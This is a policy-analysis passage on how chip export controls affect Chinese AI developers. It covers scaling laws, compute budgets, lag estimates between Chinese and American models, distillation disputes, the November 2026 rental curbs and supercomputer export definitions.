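N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes from limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

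If a developer divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), which is about −0.15. With a tenth of the compute, the reducible loss is therefore about 40 percent higher (10^0.15 ≈ 1.4).

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have a reducible loss of about 0.09 on top of an irreducible loss of 1.69. A run with a tenth of the compute would have a reducible loss of about 0.13, so its total loss would be only about 2 percent higher. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the runs in their paper. The difference could still matter in practice, because the remaining improvements may be the ones that help with difficult reasoning.

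These exponents are now mostly of historical interest. The 2022 law corrected one from 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which had led developers to build models too large for their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasons later researchers found for that error, including experiments that were too small and a count that left out some of the parameters. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 2022 data and got exponents under which a tenfold shortfall in computing power raises the reducible loss by about 50 percent, rather than about 40.

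Developers also stopped following the 2022 recipe, which called for about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on about 670 tokens per activated parameter. Training a smaller model on more text takes extra compute once, but reduces the compute needed each time someone uses the model.

*No Second Run* (2026), a technical report on a model with 3 billion activated parameters, questions whether small runs can predict large ones when the data, model design and software all change together. Its developers stopped two pilot runs early and used them to find faults. At 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The second pilot needed 3 trillion tokens to reach 56.5. Better data and fewer faults therefore cut the tokens needed to reach that level by about two-thirds, a larger reduction than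 many chip shortages would force.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss usually goes with a more capable model, but we can't tell from the loss which tasks the model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a directly measured quantity such as loss, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear suddenly. A 2 percent difference in loss could therefore have no effect on one task but determine whether the model can do another.

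Post-training, the stage that teaches models to follow instructions and solve tasks, complicates the comparison further. *No Second Run* notes that models often rank differently after post-training than they did before it. Some of the paper's checkpoints seemed to have stopped improving on ordinary benchmarks, but they gained more from post-training than earlier checkpoints did.

Grok 4's large training run gave xAI no clear lead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained the model on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If so, a developer with the largest run can lose part of its advantage by using weaker methods, though this doesn't help a competitor that lacks both the chips and the better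 methods.

### Why a national total does not settle the matter

On paper, China has far more compute than any single training run needs. The 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, enough for nine runs the size of GPT-6 Astra.

But those chips belong to many companies and are spread across too many buildings to work together on one run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Many of the chips are also poorly suited to frontier training. Epoch AI guesses, from a study of job advertisements, that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models.

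A single large chip purchase could matter even if it made up a small share of the national total. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would provide almost as much compute in 90 days as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

American compute is also spread out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to other companies and other kinds of AI.

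### How a laboratory spends its compute

Even within a laboratory, the final training run accounts for only a small share of spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu compared the two amounts at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
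|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate each run's cost from its compute and from assumed values for utilisation and price per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent.

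Inference competes with R&D for chips. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per activated parameter, a third of what training on one takes. A model's inference compute therefore equals its pre-training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was pre-trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would be about 100 trillion tokens. Inference matches pre-training in chip-hours after fewer tokens, because chip utilisation is lower during inference.

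Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. It also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. OpenAI's accounts suggest a larger share for R&D. TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, probably in large part for computing, while its total cost of revenue, which includes inference, was $7.5 billion. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has since risen steeply, reaching nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

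These shares are why a laboratory with so many chips does so few large training runs. If OpenAI gives half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final runs, about 87,000 are available for those runs. Running all year at 40 percent utilisation, these chips would perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than one GPT-6 Astra training run.

A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could put half of its chips into one run for 90 days and reach about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. During those months it would have far fewer chips for experiments and customers. Developers use experiments to learn which methods will work in a large run, so a laboratory that cuts them risks using poor methods in its one large run. A shortage of chips can therefore weaken a model even when the final run looks large enough.

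Some of the difference between American and Chinese runs comes from money. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, renting enough H100s to train GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.3 billion, nine times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Small Chinese developers could not afford such a run even if the US government lifted every restriction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could, so chip limits are more likely to be holding them back.

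### Better algorithms

The main objection to counting FLOP is that developers keep finding ways to achieve more with less computing power. In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, partly because of cheaper hardware and partly because of better algorithms.

Pilz and colleagues show that gains in compute efficiency have two effects. The access effect lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance, so poorer developers can reach it later. The performance effect lets every developer achieve more with the compute it already has. If all developers can use the same improvements, those with the most compute stay ahead while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

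This result depends on the task and on who gets the improvements. When performance has a ceiling, the leader reaches a point where it can't improve further and the others catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. In direct competition, such as trading or cyberattack and defence, even a small lead may be very valuable. A leader widens its lead by keeping its methods secret. If it publishes its model's parameters, others can use the model without training their own.

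Published methods for reducing computation also help richer rivals. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor. American laboratories can use the same techniques on many more chips.

Some improvements also save more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Most of the later improvements they tested cut compute by the same factor at every scale, and together these saved less than a factor of ten. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the move to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data accounted for 88 percent of the gains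 on a logarithmic scale.

If this holds, part of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from using more compute, and a developer without that compute misses out on it. The evidence is fairly thin, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and that the conclusion extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. It thinks better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and good data helps small runs too.

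Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall. The author doubts that they can invent better methods faster than the leaders, since testing methods takes compute and the leaders can pay more for researchers. Copying helps them more, but the leaders copy too, and a follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps followers most. The author guesses that it cuts a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

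### A tenfold shortfall in years

Estimates of algorithmic progress make it possible to convert a shortage of compute into a delay. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g every year, a developer whose compute stays at a tenth of the leader's present level reaches the leader's present ability after

years = log 10 ÷ log g

Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is that g is about 10, which gives a delay of one year. Its 80 percent interval for g runs from 2, which gives a delay of 3.3 years, to 50, which gives a delay of seven months.

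Other estimates of g differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which excludes many ways of improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running models at a given benchmark score and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares the company's model with its predecessor from a year earlier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach an ability other models already had.

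| Estimate | Yearly factor | Delay from a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Moonshot AI | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

The higher estimates are more relevant to a developer trying to catch up, because it can use better data and distillation as well as new algorithms. But these estimates may be too high, since developers can tune a small model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.

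The delay also depends on whether the follower's compute grows. If it stays flat while the leader's grows fivefold a year, a tenfold shortfall becomes fiftyfold after a year. At Epoch AI's rate, with methods improving tenfold a year, the delay lengthens from 12 months to 20. If both companies' compute grows fivefold a year, more chips and better methods together raise the follower's effective compute 50-fold a year, and it trails by a steady seven months. If methods improve threefold a year instead of tenfold, it trails by ten months.

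The hundredfold difference in training compute between GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would double these delays. At Epoch AI's rate, DeepSeek would trail OpenAI by about 14 months if its compute grew as fast as OpenAI's, and by two years if its compute did not grow.

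## What has happened at Chinese AI companies

Chinese companies keep releasing AI models that come close to the best American ones, despite having much less compute. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Chip shortages probably explain a good part of this lag, but Chinese companies also have less money and less mature software. Copying the leaders helps them keep up.

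### How evaluators measure a lag

The lag between Chinese and American models is usually measured by how long ago American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored about 145 on the index. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come just short of that on 31 March, and OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April, so the lag was about seven months. The scores are uncertain. At the low end of its confidence interval, K2 Thinking only matched OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which would make the lag nearly 11 months.

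The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, uses a method from the design of school examinations. It assumes that

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

and finds the difficulties and capabilities that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it eight months behind the frontier, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

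The tests DeepSeek itself chose implied a lag of only two months. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored almost the same on well-known mathematics competitions, but on an unpublished programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can tune models to well-known ones. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its parent department also writes the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

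### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and some observers concluded that China had nearly caught up. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested a gap of three to five months, down from six to nine.

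Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's index and, using a preliminary score, about five months on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its index's weight to short coding problems and to agentic tasks.

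K3 is also much better at some things than others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder) reports that K3 came first in a contest for building web pages but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some American models score close to 90 percent. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

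Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing countries, because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares general ability, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares cybersecurity ability.

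| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models (Edwards and Emberson) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek's choice of tests) | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.5 months |
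| Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 5 months |
| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Chinese AI companies' lag behind American ones was probably shrinking slightly until the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British government estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Over the same period, the gap between American and Chinese chips widened.

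### What a lag in months leaves out

A company's lag is shortest when it releases a model and grows until its next release. American models had passed K3's score on Epoch AI's index by early February 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, while K3's preliminary score was about 156. Unless another Chinese model had beaten K3 by then, the lag had grown from five months at K3's release to nine months in November.

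The lag in months can also stay small while the gap in ability grows. Edwards and Emberson measured a four-month lag and a gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag was shorter because the leaders were evidently improving faster than usual in early 2026.

Percentages can make the gap between the top American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that this gap had "closed almost completely", and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. But on Epoch AI's index, the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is only about 5 percent of the leading score.

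scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a model eight months behind would manage tasks only a quarter as long. American companies also sometimes hold back their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and comparisons of released models don't count that time. scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about 11 months after the announcement.

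### DeepSeek's low-cost models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the 2022 controls. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 describes training a model with 37 billion activated parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

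In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, using 512 H800s.

H800s were legal imports, and DeepSeek's cluster used less than 2 percent of the 116,000 that ChinaTalk counts, so these models don't prove that export controls failed, although many critics of the controls treated them as proof. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, which would have given DeepSeek plenty of American chips for the experiments that led to its cheap final run.

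The gain in efficiency was still real. V3 was trained with about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 from 2023, and an updated V3 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

DeepSeek's later papers describe compute as a limit. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper of December 2025 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute, which the researchers planned to increase. V4 Pro followed in April 2026 with nearly three times V3's compute, but less than half of GPT-4's. Between V3 and V4 Pro, DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, while compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

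It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The official offered no public evidence. DeepSeek also adapted V4 for inference on Huawei's chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used for training.

### Training on Huawei's chips

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them following R1's success. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software for a delay to the model,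 although slow data labelling also contributed.

Training a model on an immature system is harder than running inference on it. During training, the chips must communicate constantly, a chip failure interrupts the work, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks until the model stops improving. Inference usually uses a few chips at a time, and a company can repeat a failed request.

Training a large model on Ascends is possible, though. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 percent utilisation, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on the H800. But Huawei designed the chips, wrote the software and could shape the model to fit them, so its success doesn't show that another company could switch to Ascends without losing months.

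Alibaba has made a similar claim for chips from its own design division, T-Head. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November 2026 that the chips could already "fully" support training even ultra-large models (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But Wu didn't expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028, so even if the chips are suitable, Alibaba may not have enough of them.

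### November 2026

The American restrictions on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November 2026, allow a rare before-and-after comparison. Some of the accounts come from executives speaking on the record, and others from unnamed people quoted in a Reuters story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

| Company | Effect | Who described it | Has it happened? |
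|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model will take longer to train | Its president, on an earnings call | Forecast |
| Alibaba | Cloud revenue growth could slow to 30–45 percent | Its chief executive, on an earnings call | Forecast |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two unnamed people | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later | One unnamed person | Forecast |
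| Moonshot | The interval between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more | Unnamed people | Forecast, if it loses all overseas compute |

The statements from Tencent and Alibaba deserve some weight because executives on earnings calls usually want to reassure investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." He also predicted that the restrictions would speed up the Chinese chip industry, and Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports the same expectation that domestic supply will catch up. Wu thought it was too early to know how the restrictions would affect Alibaba's Qwen models.

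Alibaba's forecast is the easiest to quantify. Its AI and cloud revenue grew by 53 percent in the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan. If that growth rate continued, quarterly revenue would reach about 93 billion yuan a year later. With growth of 30 to 45 percent, it would reach 79 to 88 billion, which is 5 to 15 percent less. Wu expects growth to recover to at least 50 percent by 2028.

Only GLM-5.5 is already late, and the new rule can't have caused most of that delay, because Z.ai had planned the release for the same month the rule took effect. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November. A model that much larger could easily take longer than planned even with enough chips.

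Moonshot seems to depend more heavily on rented chips. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. If K3's pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot could have finished it in 90 days with about 6,500 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The same run would take more than two years with 760 H100s, which is roughly the most Moonshot can now rent in one data centre before the supplier needs a licence.

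Doubling the release interval would also raise Moonshot's average lag. If each new model trails the frontier by five months at release, the lag averages eight months with a release every six months and 11 months with a release every 12. China's overall lag would grow less, since other Chinese companies release models in between. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release Kimi K4 in January 2027, but KIberblick expects it in mid-2027 if the company loses its overseas compute.

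*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. CAISI had already measured a lag almost that long in April, so a nine-month lag would be weak evidence that the new restrictions had worked. The restrictions may have affected the chip rental market sooner than the models. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 has fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19.

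### Distillation

Distillation makes the effect of chip limits harder to judge because it lets a company benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. The American developer has already spent heavily on experiments and reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving problems. A follower can train its own model on the American model's worked solutions, or use the American model to grade its own model's answers.

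In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. So distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can't replace pre-training, but it can make a large difference in post-training, which uses far less data and depends more on the quality of that data.

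The accusations resumed with K3. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes allegations that Moonshot had distilled American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation clearly explains part of K3's capabilities, but nowhere near all of them, and notes that K3's preliminary score lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This suggests that copying the newest American models gave K3 no unusual boost. But Chinese companies were probably distilling earlier models too, so the trend may already include some of the benefit of distillation.

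American companies now share information about suspicious accounts and block them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot switched to other models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. These defences improved in the same months that Washington restricted access to rented chips, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

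Blocking distillation hurts a company most when it is already short of chips. A company with plenty of chips can generate its own training data and run its own experiments, so it has less need for answers from a competitor's models.

### Money, software and published research

Even the largest Chinese companies have had less to spend on compute than their American rivals. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

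Money has since become less of a limit for the largest Chinese companies. Tencent's capital spending reached $12.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier, and Alibaba spent $7.5 billion. The four American companies' plans average about $40 billion per company per quarter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

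A comparison with Europe suggests that access to advanced chips isn't enough to put a company ahead of Chinese developers. The French company Mistral can buy any chip Nvidia sells, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3, released a week earlier, scored 139. A shortage of chips can't explain why Mistral was behind, though Medium 3 wasn't necessarily the largest model Mistral could have trained.

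Immature software wastes capacity on Chinese chips, but it is only partly a separate explanation from the controls, because most Chinese developers would not be using those chips if they could buy enough from Nvidia. Some of the burden of adapting to Huawei's software therefore results from the controls. That burden should fall over time. Chan describes the Ascend 950PR as a shift towards compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA, which would make switching easier.

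Open publication helps Chinese companies avoid repeating each other's experiments. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves compute on long texts by having the model use only the most relevant earlier parts. Moonshot published a different way to reduce the compute needed for long texts, and trained K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Chan argues that this work shows genuine innovation and that distillation can't account for all of China's progress. American companies can read the same papers, but they publish less about their own methods, so open publication probably helps the trailing Chinese companies more.

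### How a large compute gap can produce a small lag

By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used almost 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, but the two models scored about the same on ability (138.7 for Grok 3 and 139.3 for R1). As with Grok 4, the reason may be that xAI's methods were weaker.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a better comparison because it was at the frontier. A speculative estimate puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking. If methods keep improving and compute keeps growing at the rates Epoch AI considers most likely, a 16-fold shortfall in compute would put a model about eight months behind, close to K2 Thinking's measured lag of seven months.

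The compute gap is therefore large enough to explain the whole lag, though the match between the predicted and actual lag is partly luck. The prediction varies from six to 14 months across Epoch AI's range for the effect of better methods. The calculation also doesn't specify how the follower gets better methods. Distillation, published research and its own ideas all help, and without them the same shortfall in chips would lead to a longer lag.

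A follower also avoids many failed experiments because the leader's released model shows which abilities are achievable. This helps the follower stay close behind but helps it much less to get ahead. Chinese models' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American models' since autumn 2025, according to scaling01, but Epoch AI's index shows no such convergence.

### Shortages in serving customers

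A company trains a flagship model once or twice a year, but it needs chips to run the model every day, and more of them as use grows. At 40 percent utilisation, about 3,200 H100s could pre-train DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90 days. Serving 100 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day would take about 5,700 H100s at 20 percent utilisation for as long as the service runs, plus more to cover busy hours. Agents that work through long tasks can use a hundred times as many tokens per person.

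Chinese developers have had to turn customers away. In February 2025, soon after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to outside developers for several weeks because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it warned that a lack of advanced compute severely limited how many requests it could handle. It expected to cut the model's price once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume.

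DeepSeek's prices were still low. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. But a company can charge low prices without having enough chips to serve everyone who wants its model.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected no effect on the company's cloud business because inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau added that this was especially true of Tencent's smaller, more efficient models. Alibaba expects slower growth, but it sells computing power to many outside customers, who may want larger models. Both forecasts can be right, since a company can save a lot of compute by answering most questions with a small model.

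Because domestic chips can handle much of the inference, Chinese companies can reserve their scarce Nvidia chips for training. This protects their best models, but customers experience the shortage as usage limits, slower answers or less capable models. A company that turns customers away also earns less to spend on its next model, so a shortage of chips for inference can eventually slow training too.

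## Supercomputers and the simulation of weapons

China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranked first on the June and November 2026 lists of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers (TOP500, 2026). It is small for AI, with a peak rate at 16-bit precision equal to that of about 11,000 H100s, or 0.4 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk counted for Chinese companies. A country can therefore be badly short of chips for AI and still have enough for the largest scientific simulations.

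### How a supercomputer differs from an AI cluster

A simulation of the air around a missile divides the space into millions or billions of cells. The computer works out how the pressure, temperature and speed in each cell change over a tiny interval of time, then repeats this for the next interval, often millions of times. Rounding errors can build up over that many steps, so simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. AI models work well with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three digits, or even shorter ones.

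Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up a lot of space on a chip. An H100 can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but Nvidia's newer B300 does little more than one trillion, because Nvidia used the space for low-precision arithmetic. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a figure of 60 trillion for the LX2, the processor in LineShine. The LX2 is a general-purpose processor with built-in circuits for multiplying matrices, so LineShine needs no separate accelerators.

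Both kinds of machine need fast links. In a simulation, each cell needs the latest values from its neighbours before the next step, so processors exchange many small messages and often wait for the slowest. Low delay therefore matters as much as a high data rate. In LineShine, a message takes about a microsecond per network hop.

TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack, a test that has them solve a huge system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second). El Capitan, which American nuclear-weapons scientists use at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1.809 exaflops. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a test that, like many real simulations, depends mainly on how fast a machine can move data.

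On a third test, which lets computers do most of the work in low-precision arithmetic and then correct the answer, El Capitan is twice as fast as LineShine. Low-precision hardware can evidently speed up some scientific calculations, so AI chips could be somewhat useful to weapons designers too.

### The export definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (0.1 exaflops) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That volume corresponds to 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high, and can include the empty space between racks.

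Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply many kinds of parts meant for such a machine in China. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold, so the definition also covers many AI clusters. LineShine exceeds that threshold 27 times over, on little more than half the floor area. Because the definition includes a volume limit, it depends on how densely the computing power is packed. A country using older chips could stay under the threshold by spreading a machine over a larger building, though longer links would slow it down.

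In 2006, American officials chose to measure supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. They also considered memory and link speeds, but found these hard to define or dependent on manufacturers' confidential data (Federal Register, 2006). Their measure can overrate a machine with slow memory.

### The refusal of Intel chips for Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013. It used Intel processors and Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. Its developer, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, planned to upgrade the machine with Intel's next accelerator.

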